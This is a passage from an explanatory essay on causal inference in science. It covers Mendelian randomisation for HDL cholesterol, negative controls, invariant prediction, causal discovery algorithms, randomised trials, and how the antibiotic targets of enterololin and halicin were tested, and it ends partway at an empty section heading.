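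Studies of variants that lower HDL cholesterol support the same conclusion. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes research on Danish carriers of mutations in the gene ABCA1, whose HDL cholesterol was 17 mg/dL below normal. In one of the study populations, a difference of that size was associated with a 70% higher rate of heart disease. But the carriers' odds of heart disease were 0.93 times those of other people, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 1.62.

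Other variants show how the method can mislead. If HDL cholesterol itself affected the risk of heart disease, every valid instrument for it should give roughly the same ratio. But *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes a variant in the gene SCARB1 that raises both HDL cholesterol and the risk, and a variant in LCAT that lowers HDL cholesterol without raising the risk. It also describes two variants affecting the protein CETP that raise HDL cholesterol and are associated with a lower risk. Someone who had studied only the CETP variants would have concluded that HDL protects the heart.

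Many variants that affect HDL cholesterol also affect other blood fats, and those in CETP probably do too. A drug that blocks the CETP protein raised patients' HDL cholesterol and lowered their LDL cholesterol, so CETP variants may lower the risk through LDL. Disagreement between variants is the main warning that some act by other routes, and only researchers with several variants can check for it. Agreement is less informative, because variants that all alter LDL as well would agree on the wrong answer. A variant in a gene with a well-understood function, such as LIPG, is easier to defend than a long list of variants found by their correlation with X.

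These results don't show that HDL particles have no effect. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, a review of treatments, describes later genetic studies in which larger HDL particles were associated with higher risk, and more cholesterol in medium-sized particles with lower risk. These characteristics are hard to change separately, so the possibility that the genetic variants affect risk by other routes is an even greater concern in these studies. Still, the studies suggest that "HDL cholesterol" lumps together several things with different effects.

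### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is already known to be zero. If the analysis still finds an effect, something other than causation is producing it, and that bias has probably distorted the main result too.

Suppose that Z in the worked example also makes a second outcome, N, more common, and that X cannot affect N. N occurs in 40% of people with Z and 10% of people without it. Among people with X, 80% of whom have Z, the rate of N is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34%. Among people without X, 20% of whom have Z, it is 16%. Researchers can therefore see, without measuring Z, that X is associated with an outcome it cannot affect, and that the association between X and Y needs another explanation.

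In a 2006 study of over 70,000 Americans aged 65 or older, Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that people vaccinated against flu were 44% less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated people. But they were already 61% less likely to die in the weeks before the season, when there was little flu to prevent. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, and this bias was big enough to account for the whole apparent benefit. That does not show that the vaccine had no benefit.

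An exposure can also serve as the control. To find out whether a mother's smoking during pregnancy affects her child's later health, researchers can compare it with the father's smoking, which reflects much the same family circumstances but is far less likely to reach the fetus. If the child's health is as strongly associated with the father's smoking as with the mother's, family circumstances are the more likely explanation.

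The pneumonia researchers could have used measurements taken on arrival, which hospital treatment cannot change, as a negative control to separate two explanations of the asthma finding. If asthmatics had better blood oxygen on arrival than other patients, selective admission or seeking help sooner must be part of the explanation. If they arrived just as ill and still died less often, intensive care becomes the better explanation.

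The method depends on the control sharing the main comparison's confounders. If Z did not influence N, the rate of N would be the same with and without X, and the analysis would pass even though Z still distorted the result for Y. A pass is therefore convincing only if there is good reason to think the control would have revealed the suspected bias. A failure can also mislead if the control has its own confounder or if X does affect it.

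### Relationships that hold in different settings

Pooling records from several hospitals or years can hide a shortcut, but keeping them separate can help to find causes. If a regression includes all the direct causes of Y, the relationship between them and Y should stay the same when something else in the system changes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a test:

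1. The analyst divides the data into settings, such as normal conditions and conditions after various interventions. It isn't necessary to know what each intervention changed, but none may act directly on Y, and the division may not depend on Y or on anything Y causes.
2. For every possible subset of the inputs, including the empty one, the analyst fits a regression of Y to the pooled data.
3. The analyst tests whether the errors of each regression have the same mean and the same variance in every setting, and rejects the subset if they don't.
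4. The inputs that appear in every surviving subset are the ones the analyst may call causes.

Suppose x1 causes y and y causes x2, with y = x1 + noise and x2 = y + noise. Both noise terms have variance 1, and x1 has variance 1 in setting A and 4 in setting B. For simplicity, the table gives the best regression within each setting.

| Inputs | Setting A: coefficients | Setting A: error | Setting B: coefficients | Setting B: error | Result |
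|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 5 | Rejected |
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Survives |
| x2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Rejected |
| x1 and x2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | Survives |

Two subsets pass, and x1 is the only input in both, so the test correctly identifies only x1 as a cause. The regression in the last row, which uses both inputs, is perfectly stable and predicts y twice as accurately as the regression on x1 alone, but it gives half the weight to x2, which has no effect on y.

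The test rarely lists an input that isn't a direct cause. At the 5% level, the set of true direct causes passes at least 95% of the time, and when it does, any input found in every passing subset must be a direct cause. But the test often lists no causes. With data from only one setting, for example, the empty subset passes, so no input is in every passing subset.

In simulations, the invariance test kept the rate of false causes at or below 5%, while the rates for other methods reached 40% and higher. But another method, LiNGAM, was best at finding the complete set of causes in 54 of 100 simulated scenarios, and the invariance test was best in 23.

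Peters and colleagues also applied the test to yeast, using measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. When the test predicted that one gene affected another, they checked the prediction against data from the strain without the first gene, which they had left out of the analysis. A prediction counted as correct if the second gene's activity in that strain fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its normal range. The test made eight predictions that they could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time, and each rival method got only one or two of its top eight predictions right. When the researchers relaxed a requirement on how well the model had to fit, the test made 21 predictions and nine were correct, so its accuracy depends on how strict that requirement is.

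The settings need not come from a laboratory. The same paper used records of 4,739 American pupils, split by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college. The method rejected all but 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of the recorded attributes. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree had a clear effect on whether the pupil earned a degree.

The main assumption is that no hidden confounder links the causes to Y. When it fails, often no subset survives, and the analyst can then infer that the assumptions are wrong. Peters and colleagues therefore made no prediction for a gene unless at least one subset fitted well. But a wrong subset can survive by chance, especially if the settings barely differ, and then the analyst gets no warning.

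### Why robust predictors need not be causal

Many researchers have concluded from the idea of invariance that a model that uses only causes should keep working in new settings. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks about health, work, education and politics. For each task, they used published research to sort the inputs into causes, possible causes and the rest. The models that used all the inputs were always the most accurate, and the models that used only causes didn't lose less accuracy in new settings.

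Adding consequences of the outcome to its causes as inputs also improved accuracy in new settings, in all five tasks that had such consequences. One of these tasks was to predict whether a person has diabetes, and the inputs included high blood pressure and heart disease, which diabetes makes more likely. Nastl and Hardt ran about 500,000 models in total, partly to check that misclassifying one input would not change the conclusion. Methods designed to learn invariant relationships did no better than ordinary ones.

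Nastl and Hardt don't claim that the theory is wrong, only that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these. Later papers dispute what the experiment tested. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks and found that many of the supposed causes were the inputs whose relationship with the outcome changed most between settings. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. They infer that the inputs were not really causes, or that hidden confounders distorted their relationships with the outcome. Nastl and Hardt raise a third possibility, that the effect of a cause can differ from place to place. For example, smaller classes helped pupils in Tennessee but much less in California.

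Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the better predictions from using all inputs to hidden confounders that vary between settings. For instance, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps. Extra inputs that reflect the policies then improve prediction without being causes. In their experiments on tasks of the same kind, boosted trees averaged 69.9% accuracy in new settings with only the causal inputs and 77.0% with all inputs. They also measured changes between settings in the inputs, the outcomes and the relationship between them. Hidden confounding would produce those changes, but other things could too, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. If it is right, an analyst who reads the better model's weights as effects is mistaking confounded associations for causal ones.

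The new settings may also have been too mild. In the example with x1 and x2, the regression on both inputs had half the error of the causal one in both settings. Now suppose somebody sets x2 from outside, so that it no longer depends on y but keeps its setting A variance of 3. The error of the regression on both inputs then rises from 0.5 to 2, while the error of the regression on x1 alone stays at 1. Machlanski and colleagues simulated a similar reversal, in which the non-causal inputs changed the direction of their relationship with the outcome, and the causal model predicted better. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that most popular tests of robustness contain no such change, and recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation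 Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, also show that good overall accuracy in a new setting can hide groups of cases where relying on a non-causal association does harm.

A finding that holds in ten hospitals has therefore passed a test only if the suspected link was absent in at least one of them. For the asthma model, one hospital that treats asthmatics like everybody else would be a better test than nine that send them to intensive care. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods might well be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital.

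### Inferring the graph from the data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the causal graph, mostly from conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if they are unrelated among cases that share a value of the third. In the worked example, X and Y are associated in the whole population but unrelated among people with Z and among people without it. An algorithm would conclude that X and Y have no direct link and that each is linked to Z.

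The data do not determine the direction of the links. They fit a graph in which Z causes both X and Y, as the example assumed, but they fit equally well a graph in which X causes Z and Z causes Y, or one in which Y causes Z and Z causes X. These three graphs form an equivalence class, meaning that they all imply the same conditional independencies. In the first graph, setting X does not affect Y. In the second, giving everybody X would give 80% of them Z, and the rate of Y would be 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, while taking X away would reduce it to 20%. Even an analyst who has recorded Z therefore needs to know that Z comes before X to get the right answer from the adjustment formula.

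Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes instead of removing one. Algorithms get most of their information about causal direction from colliders.

The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows for hidden common causes and selection bias. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or with some of the other variables held fixed. It then adds arrowheads at colliders and works out which other marks follow. Each end of a remaining link has one of three marks. An arrowhead at Z means that Z does not cause the variable at the other end. A tail at Z means that Z does cause it, if there is no selection bias. A circle means that the mark is an arrowhead in some graphs in the class and a tail in others. In the example, every mark would be a circle.

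Outside knowledge can replace some circles. Van Aalst and colleagues mention anchorFCI, a version that uses variables that nothing else in the data can cause, such as genetic variants. Suppose the records include the variant that makes X 10 points more common. If Z causes X, carriers have Z no more often than other people. If X causes Z, 56% of carriers have Z, compared with 50% of others. The first result puts an arrowhead at X on its link with Z, which rules out X as a cause of Z or Y. The second gives a chain from the variant to X to Z to Y. Sometimes the analyst can estimate an effect even when circles remain, because every graph in the class gives it the same value.

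All of this relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph makes them so, and never because two effects happen to cancel. The imaginary treatment in the previous section breaks this assumption. It raised survival but showed no association with it in the data, so an algorithm would delete the link. The dependencies must also be strong enough to detect. With 500 carriers and 500 non-carriers, a standard test would usually find the 10-point difference in X but would miss the 6-point difference in Z about half the time. The algorithm would then treat the variant and Z as independent, draw the arrowhead at X, and rule out a real cause. As van Aalst and colleagues note, such mistakes spread through the graph without warning. They describe a newer method, dcFCI, that returns a ranked list of candidate graphs instead of one.

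### Simulated benchmarks and real interventions

Because true causal graphs are rarely known, researchers usually test these algorithms on simulated data. In 2021 Alexander Reisach and two colleagues showed that variance often reveals the causal order in common simulations. Suppose x1 has variance 1, x2 is x1 plus noise, and x3 is x2 plus noise, with each noise also of variance 1. The variances are 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers their causal order. Real variances depend on the units, so recording x1 in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million and puts it last. Reisach's team found that a simple procedure based on sorting by variance did about as well as some leading algorithms on the usual simulations, and that those algorithms did much worse after the researchers put all the variables on the same scale. The problem affects algorithms that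 are sensitive to scale, which the usual versions of FCI are not, because changing units does not change a correlation.

Results on real data are less encouraging. Nastl and Hardt ran several discovery algorithms on their tasks. FCI returned a cause of the outcome in only one of 14 tasks, and PC, an older relative that assumes no hidden common causes, did so in four. PC listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though the effect more plausibly runs the other way. The invariance test returned a cause in one of the six tasks where they ran it.

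Gene experiments provide a better test of causal discovery algorithms, because researchers can switch off a gene and see what changes. CausalBench, a benchmark by Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, uses measurements of individual cells from experiments that did this for many genes. Many algorithms could not handle so many variables. Algorithms that used the intervention data did no better than those that used only data from undisturbed cells, although interventions help a great deal in simulations. Given these results, the six correct predictions out of eight in yeast look more like a result of making few predictions than a sign that algorithms are close to recovering the whole network.

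In 2025, Juan Gamella and colleagues built causal chambers, a small computer-controlled wind tunnel and light tunnel in which experimenters can set parts such as the fans or the light source and record sensor readings. The physics is well understood, so the researchers know the true causal graph and can check any arrow in it by intervening. If a method fails there, unknown biology can't explain the failure, but success would be only weak evidence that the method works on a system with thousands of interacting parts.

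### Gut bacteria and depression

People with depression tend to have different gut bacteria from other people. The bacteria might contribute to depression, or depression might change what people eat and so alter their gut bacteria, and a hidden factor could affect both. According to van Aalst and colleagues, Leon Fehse and colleagues (2026) used causal discovery to find which effects of bacteria on depression the data could identify, then estimated those effects using only observational data. Adèle Ribeiro, who helped develop some of the algorithms, is an author of both papers. Fehse's team concluded that the results suggest gut bacteria contribute causally to depression in humans.

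*Brain-gut-microbiota axis*, a 2026 review, is more cautious and says that current evidence does not settle whether the relationship is causal or which way it runs. Poor diet, inactivity, bad sleep and antidepressants can all change gut bacteria. Fehse's team reported that the differences they found did not depend on antidepressants, but diet and sleep are harder to rule out. FCI can represent a hidden common cause, but only if the independence tests are correct, and these tests are difficult because gut bacteria are numerous, variable and strongly related to one another. The study is a good reason to test particular bacteria in an experiment, but it provides only weak grounds for treating patients.

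### Choosing a method

Mendelian randomisation suits findings about something that genes influence directly, such as a protein or a fat in the blood. It is most convincing when several variants give similar results, at least one acts through a gene whose function is well understood, and the same analysis detects an already established cause, as it did for LDL. It is of little use when no variant strongly affects the exposure, or when many variants affect it by poorly understood routes.

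Other instruments come from the way an organisation happens to assign its work. In the customer-retention example, the effect of discounts could not be estimated because nobody had recorded how much each customer needed the product. If the company assigned customers to sales staff in rotation, and some staff habitually gave bigger discounts, the assigned staff member would be an instrument for the discount. The argument would fail if the generous staff also telephoned more often, because the calls would increase renewals whatever the discount.

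Negative controls can be used with almost any adjusted estimate and usually need only data the analyst already has. They are the natural first check when someone suspects a confounder but cannot measure it. The invariance test needs settings that really differ, preferably because somebody intervened, and few enough candidate inputs that the analyst can test their subsets. Discovery algorithms are useful earlier, when there are many variables, a large sample and no agreed causal graph, and the aim is to choose which links to test by experiment.

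None of these methods would have made up for the lack of home-treated patients in the pneumonia records. The team would have had to find hospitals that sent some similar patients home, or run a trial.

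## Testing the link by experiment

Even when an experiment sets X from outside, it matters who chooses the value. If doctors chose which pneumonia patients to treat at home, they would choose the ones who looked well, so a low death rate at home would be poor evidence about other patients.

### What randomising X achieves

With random assignment, nobody chooses who gets X. If a coin toss decides, nothing about the patients can influence X, so X and Y cannot share a cause. In a causal graph, an arrow from the coin toss replaces every other arrow into X. This removes all the back-door paths from X to Y, including those through variables that nobody has thought of.

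In the first worked example, an unrecorded condition Z produced the whole association between X and Y. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of the 1,000 people, and the coins happen to split both groups evenly:

| | People given X | of whom have Y | People not given X | of whom have Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z present (500) | 250 | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| Z absent (500) | 250 | 25 | 250 | 25 |
| Everyone (1,000) | 500 | 175 | 500 | 175 |

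The rate of Y is 35% in both groups, so X has no effect. In the other population with identical records, X raises the chance of Y from 20% to 50%, and the same trial would find 250 cases of Y in the group given X and 100 in the group without it. Neither trial requires measuring Z.

Coin flips do not divide people with Z exactly evenly between the groups. With 500 people in each group, the share with Z typically differs by about 3 percentage points, which shifts the rate of Y by about 1.6 points. The trial's confidence interval allows for this error, which is typically smaller in a larger trial.

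Randomisation protects only the comparison between the groups as originally assigned. If patients who feel worse leave one group and the analyst ignores them, the remaining patients are no longer comparable with the other group. In laboratory work, a biologist who puts all the treated cells on one plate and all the untreated cells on another cannot separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the plate, and should assign the cells to positions on both plates at random.

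### An effect is not yet a mechanism

A randomised experiment can establish that X changes Y without showing how. The drug that blocks the CETP protein, for example, changes LDL cholesterol as well as HDL. If a trial found fewer heart attacks among people taking it, that would show that the drug prevents heart attacks, but not that the change in HDL cholesterol contributed. To test whether HDL cholesterol matters, researchers need something that changes it alone, like the LIPG variant.

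### Testing where the explanations disagree

In 1967 George Box and William Hill published a method for choosing experiments that discriminate between rival models. The underlying rule is to run the experiment under conditions where the surviving explanations predict different outcomes, and van Aalst and colleagues recommend it to biologists.

Suppose two laws could describe how fast an enzyme processes a substance at concentration c. In one, the rate is 0.1 × c. In the other, the enzyme saturates, and the rate is 10 × c ÷ (100 + c). At a concentration of 5, the predicted rates are 0.50 and 0.48, which are hard to distinguish with an instrument that has a 5% error unless the experiment is repeated many times. At a concentration of 100, the predicted rates are 10 and 5, so one measurement is enough.

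The ridge regression that attributed part of x1's effect to x2 can be tested in the same way. The model predicts that raising x2 by one unit with x1 fixed will raise y by 0.225, but the true change is 0. If y has random noise with variance 1 and x1 is the same for everyone, about 310 cases in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.225. Raising x1 and x2 together would be a poor experiment, because the model's prediction of their joint effect is off by only 0.05, and detecting that error would take about 6,300 cases in each group.

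### Tests for a mechanism

Once an effect is established, each of the following tests can exclude some wrong accounts of how it comes about.

| Test | What researchers do | What a good result excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose and response | Vary the amount of X | An effect of the procedure itself, such as the injection | Side effects also grow with dose |
| Timing | Measure each step repeatedly after changing X | Steps that begin only after Y has changed | An early step may have nothing to do with Y |
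| Removing a component | Disable a supposed intermediate, then apply X | Routes that bypass the component, if the effect disappears | The damaged cell may be unable to respond to anything |
| Restoring it (rescue) | Put the component back | Accidental damage from the removal | Whether X acts on the component directly |
| Resistance mutations | Let cells evolve under a drug and sequence the survivors | Accounts in which the mutated gene plays no part | The mutation may keep the drug out of the cell or inactive |
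| Direct measurement | Detect the binding or the intermediate product | Chains with a step that never happens | The step may happen without contributing to Y |

CRISPR, the standard tool for switching off a gene, finds its target by matching a short stretch of DNA, and it sometimes hits a similar stretch in another gene. A rescue experiment can check for this, and though easy to overlook, it is often worth the trouble. Researchers add a copy of the intended gene that CRISPR cannot recognise. If the cell recovers, losing that gene made it ill; otherwise, something else did.

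Such unintended changes are called off-target effects. Randomisation does not remove them, because every patient assigned to receive a drug gets all of its effects. The usual remedy is to change X by two methods unlikely to share a side effect, such as two drugs with different structures, or a drug and a CRISPR knockdown.

Off-target effects are a concern with new antibiotics because many were first studied for other purposes. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) reviews four compounds that interfere with the same process in bacteria. Three were previously used as drugs or research chemicals that act on human proteins. One of them, fendiline, blocks calcium channels.

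Fendiline also shows how several tests can be combined. The molecule has two mirror-image forms, and one was four times as potent as the other against the bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii*. General damage to membranes would probably not depend on which form was used, so the researchers suspected a protein. They attached to fendiline a chemical group that sticks permanently to whatever is nearby when light hits it, pulled the attached proteins out of the bacteria, and found one called LolF. Reducing the bacteria's supply of the complex that contains LolF supported the result.

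### Enterololin: a predicted target and its tests

Enterololin is an experimental antibiotic against gut bacteria that worsen Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. Jon Stokes's laboratory at McMaster University found it by testing about 11,000 molecules on a strain of *E. coli* and narrowing down the hits. These tests showed that enterololin stops the bacteria from growing, but not how.

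MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes how the team looked for the mechanism of the antibiotic, enterololin. They used DiffDock, a model that starts with rough guesses about how a molecule sits on a protein and refines them in steps. Within minutes, it predicted that enterololin binds to LolCDE, a complex that lifts lipoproteins (proteins with a fatty anchor) out of the bacterium's inner membrane and passes them to a carrier that takes them to the outer membrane. LolE binds the lipoprotein, LolC recruits the carrier, and LolD supplies the energy. The most probable position for enterololin was in LolE. *E. coli* cannot build its outer membrane without lipoproteins, and a buildup of them in the inner membrane can be toxic, so blocking LolCDE would plausibly kill it.

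The team then evolved *E. coli* that could survive enterololin and sequenced the bacteria's DNA. The mutations were in LolC or LolE. If the drug killed mainly by another route, changing either protein should not have saved the bacteria. Resistance appeared in one in 10 million to one in 100 million cells, about as often as for antibiotics with a single protein target. Resistance to a drug that killed independently through two proteins would usually require two such mutations in the same cell, which is millions of times rarer.

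These mutants are stronger evidence for the complex as the target than for the exact binding position. DiffDock favoured LolE, but some of the mutations were in LolC. The two proteins are joined, so a change in one could alter the shape of the other.

The second experiment used RNA sequencing to measure which genes the bacteria switched on or off in response to the drug. The pattern indicated a problem with lipoprotein transport. By itself, this is weaker evidence about the target, because blocking an earlier step could produce a similar pattern. Gartrell and colleagues report that lolamicin, another drug that blocks the Lol complex, affects bacteria in much the same way as globomycin, which blocks an enzyme that finishes lipoproteins before transport. The resistance mutations help distinguish between these two targets, because a drug that acted on the earlier enzyme would not be expected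 to select for changes in LolC and LolE.

In the third experiment, the team used CRISPR to reduce the bacteria's production of the expected target. Cells with less of a drug's true target usually become more sensitive to the drug, while reducing an unrelated protein should make little difference. MIT CSAIL reports that this experiment also pointed to lipoprotein transport.

Another set of tests showed why enterololin seemed weak. It took 16 micrograms per millilitre to stop the growth of the strain taken from patients. An *E. coli* strain with a leaky outer membrane and no drug-expelling pumps was 1,024 times as sensitive as its ordinary counterpart. Adding SPR741, a compound that opens the outer membrane, lowered the concentration needed against the patient strain to about 0.03 micrograms per millilitre. Enterololin evidently works well once inside. Van Aalst and colleagues note that a failed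 prediction counts against a mechanism and the test's other assumptions taken together, not against the mechanism alone. Here the assumption that the drug reaches its target was wrong for ordinary bacteria, and someone who had tested only those might have rejected the right mechanism.

Several things remained uncertain:

- The exact binding position rests on the docking prediction and the mutants. The experiments that Gartrell and colleagues describe for enterololin include no direct measurement of binding like the one for fendiline.
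- The range of bacteria it affects is unclear. Stokes's team described it as specific to one family, the Enterobacteriaceae. But with SPR741 it also had moderate activity against *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to another family and has the same type of Lol complex. Gartrell and colleagues think similarity of the target explains the range better than family does, though they cannot say why the potency differs.
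- The human safety evidence is preliminary. Enterololin was first studied as an inhibitor of Bub1, a human enzyme. It did not harm human kidney cells in early tests, and treated mice recovered faster than mice given the antibiotic vancomycin, but human trials had not begun when MIT CSAIL described the work.

It is also uncertain how much the model contributed. In MIT CSAIL's account, DiffDock supplied the lead, and the work took about six months instead of the usual 18 months to two years. In Gartrell and colleagues' account, the docking tested an existing hypothesis, and Stokes's group was already looking for more drugs against the Lol pathway after discovering one in 2023. If so, the prediction was less surprising. The laboratory evidence for the target is equally strong either way.

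### Halicin: a prediction without a mechanism

Stokes and colleagues had earlier discovered halicin through a different kind of prediction. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, in 2020 they trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop *E. coli* from growing, then applied it to databases of more than 107 million molecules. Halicin, previously studied as an inhibitor of a human enzyme, ranked highly. It killed bacteria in the laboratory and treated infections in mice.

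The network's output was only a score for growth inhibition, and the laboratory tests confirmed that prediction. Finding the mechanism required further experiments. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*, halicin removes the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria use as a source of energy.

Resistance mutations point less clearly to a mechanism for halicin than for enterololin. In *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug*, the main mutations affected protein synthesis, transport and nitroreduction, a chemical reaction that bacteria carry out on some drugs. Bacteria activate the antibiotic metronidazole by nitroreduction, and one of the mutated genes also affects resistance to it. Such a mutation may stop halicin from becoming active without showing what the active form attacks. One would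 expect mutations across several functions if halicin has no single protein target, but they do not identify its mechanism.

Training on growth inhibition alone can also weaken a model's predictions. *Inferential Mechanics Part 1* (Balabin and Kaiser, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of eight molecules that block the same protein, four at one site and four at another. At the first site, the two molecules with a methyl group are potent and the two without it are not. At the second site, the pattern is reversed. In the pooled data, half the molecules with the group are potent, and so are half of those without it, so a model would learn that the group is irrelevant even though it determines potency at each site. Whole-cell data mix even more mechanisms, and databases rarely record them.

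### Predicting experiments nobody has run

Biologists can now use CRISPR to turn genes up or down one at a time in large numbers of cells and measure how thousands of other genes respond. They cannot do this for every gene in every type of cell, so several groups have trained models to predict the missing results. Because these models predict the effects of interventions, held-out experiments can check them directly. Held-out patient records could not provide this kind of check for the pneumonia model.

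In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven models, including five foundation models pretrained on measurements of up to millions of cells. The first test used data from a cancer cell line in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

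The additive baseline adds the effects of changing each gene alone. If turning up gene A raises a third gene's activity by 1 on a logarithmic scale and turning up gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts an increase of 1.5 for both together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, in which the combined effect differs from the sum, so the models could have shown an advantage there. But none detected interactions better than a second baseline that always predicts no change. The models seldom predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and when they did, they were rarely right.

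In a second test, some of the models predicted the effects of perturbing genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model or even the average response to all the training perturbations. A linear model pretrained on perturbations in a different cell line was the most accurate, while pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only a little. This is what one would expect given the difference between observing cells and intervening on them, although data from interventions did not help the causal discovery algorithms in CausalBench.

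The test covered four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not exclude perturbations that had failed to change the gene they targeted. The main dispute since then has been about scoring. Most perturbations change few genes, so averaging the error over all genes mostly rewards a model for predicting no change. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes change by one unit. Predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 0.020. A model that predicts those 20 genes perfectly but is off by 0.15 on each of the others has an error of 0.022, so it scores worse, though a biologist would much prefer it.

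*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* finds, across 14 datasets, that common measures often fail to separate good predictions from uninformative ones. With measures that do separate them, the deep models beat the simple baselines and sometimes even the additive one. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of test cases but do poorly on about 30%. On those harder cases, the deep models were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response.

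The largest comparison so far does not settle the dispute. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures. Predicted and actual gene activity correlated above 0.95 on most datasets, and the scores were highest for perturbations that had almost no effect. When Li and colleagues instead scored the predicted changes in gene activity, the models did better on perturbations with large effects. No method worked consistently in cell types it had not trained on.

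That last task matters most to anyone hoping to skip an experiment, and simple methods remain competitive at it. Sharma and Zelezniak's *How Far Can Linear Go?* (November 2026) introduced a linear model that predicted effects in unseen cell lines better than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. A version of it can adapt to a new cell line after as few as ten measured perturbations. The paper also cites a benchmark of the reverse task, which gave models a perturbed cell and tested whether they could identify the gene the experimenters had changed. Three models designed to predict effects did little better than guessing. A model that predicts the effects of an intervention fairly well can therefore still be nearly useless for working out what caused a given state.

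The predicted direction of a gene's response is more reliable than its predicted size. A prediction for a new cell type needs at least a few measurements in that cell type. Such predictions are most useful for deciding which gene to test first.

### When the model chooses the experiments

Some laboratories now use a model to choose their next experiments. The model predicts the outcomes of possible experiments, the laboratory runs the most promising ones, and the results update the model. The data then depend on the model's earlier predictions, so a wrong prediction can keep the laboratory from running the experiments that would correct it.

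Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, simulated this with a search over five adjustable settings, as in the design of a new material. Outcomes averaged about 0.67 in a broad region A and about 0.73 in a narrower, more remote region B. The system began with 32 observations, then chose 10 experiments in each of 30 rounds, for 332 observations in total. In a similar simulation, the model's prediction error on held-out points levelled off after about 15 rounds, which would have reassured most observers, but the model identified the wrong region as best.

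The researchers then took 19 runs that had ended with the model preferring A and gave each a few more accurate observations:

| Extra observations | Runs corrected by random points | Runs corrected by points near B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

As a control, they repeated this in a world with the same earlier observations but where A really was better. None of the extra observations changed the model's correct answer there, so points near B did not push every model toward B.

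The random points failed because B's neighbourhood is a tiny part of the search space. If it covered a fifth of the range of each of the five settings, it would fill 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the space, and ten random experiments would have about a 0.3% chance of landing in it. Choosing settings at random is an inefficient way to search a large space, and it is a different procedure from randomising who gets X, which removes confounding.

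The simulation does not show how often real laboratories go wrong, because Zhang and colleagues kept only runs that had settled on A. They also knew where B was, and they offer no general method for finding an error that nobody suspects. A laboratory can still apply the rule about rival explanations when it chooses experiments. It can train a second model with a different inductive bias on the same results and reserve part of the budget for settings where the two models disagree. If both models ignore a region because neither has data from it, someone who knows the subject has to propose the experiment.

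## How strong a claim the evidence allows

The same finding can be good enough for one purpose and much too weak for another, so it makes sense to decide what the claim is for before wording it.

### When an association is enough

Forecasting needs only an association, as long as conditions stay the same. The subscription company in the customer-retention example could use its model to estimate accurately how many customers will renew next quarter, even though the model gets the effect of discounts backwards. This would require new customers to resemble the old ones and the sales staff to keep choosing discounts as they did before. If the company used the model to set the discounts, it would break the second condition.

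A model can also help choose which candidates to test without identifying a cause. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 molecules, of which 100 work, and enough money to test 200. Testing 200 at random would find about two that work. If the model's top 200 include 40 that work, the laboratory finds 20 times as many, whatever the ranking is based on. Because the laboratory tests every molecule it picks, ranking them on a misleading association wastes tests and misses working molecules, but doesn't lead to false beliefs about the molecules tested. McCormick accepts screening, design, measurement and hypothesis generation as uses that don't require a model to capture the mechanism. What the ranking is based on starts to matter when the new molecules differ from those in the training data, because an association that worked for the old ones may then fail.

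Treatment requires a stronger claim, because a doctor needs to know what the treatment does to the kind of patient who will get it. A government that wants to apply a change everywhere also needs reason to think the effect will hold in other places. It may not. Smaller classes, for example, helped pupils much more in Tennessee than in California. An explanation has to identify what produces the association, even if no decision depends on it.

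### Opaque models and missing evidence

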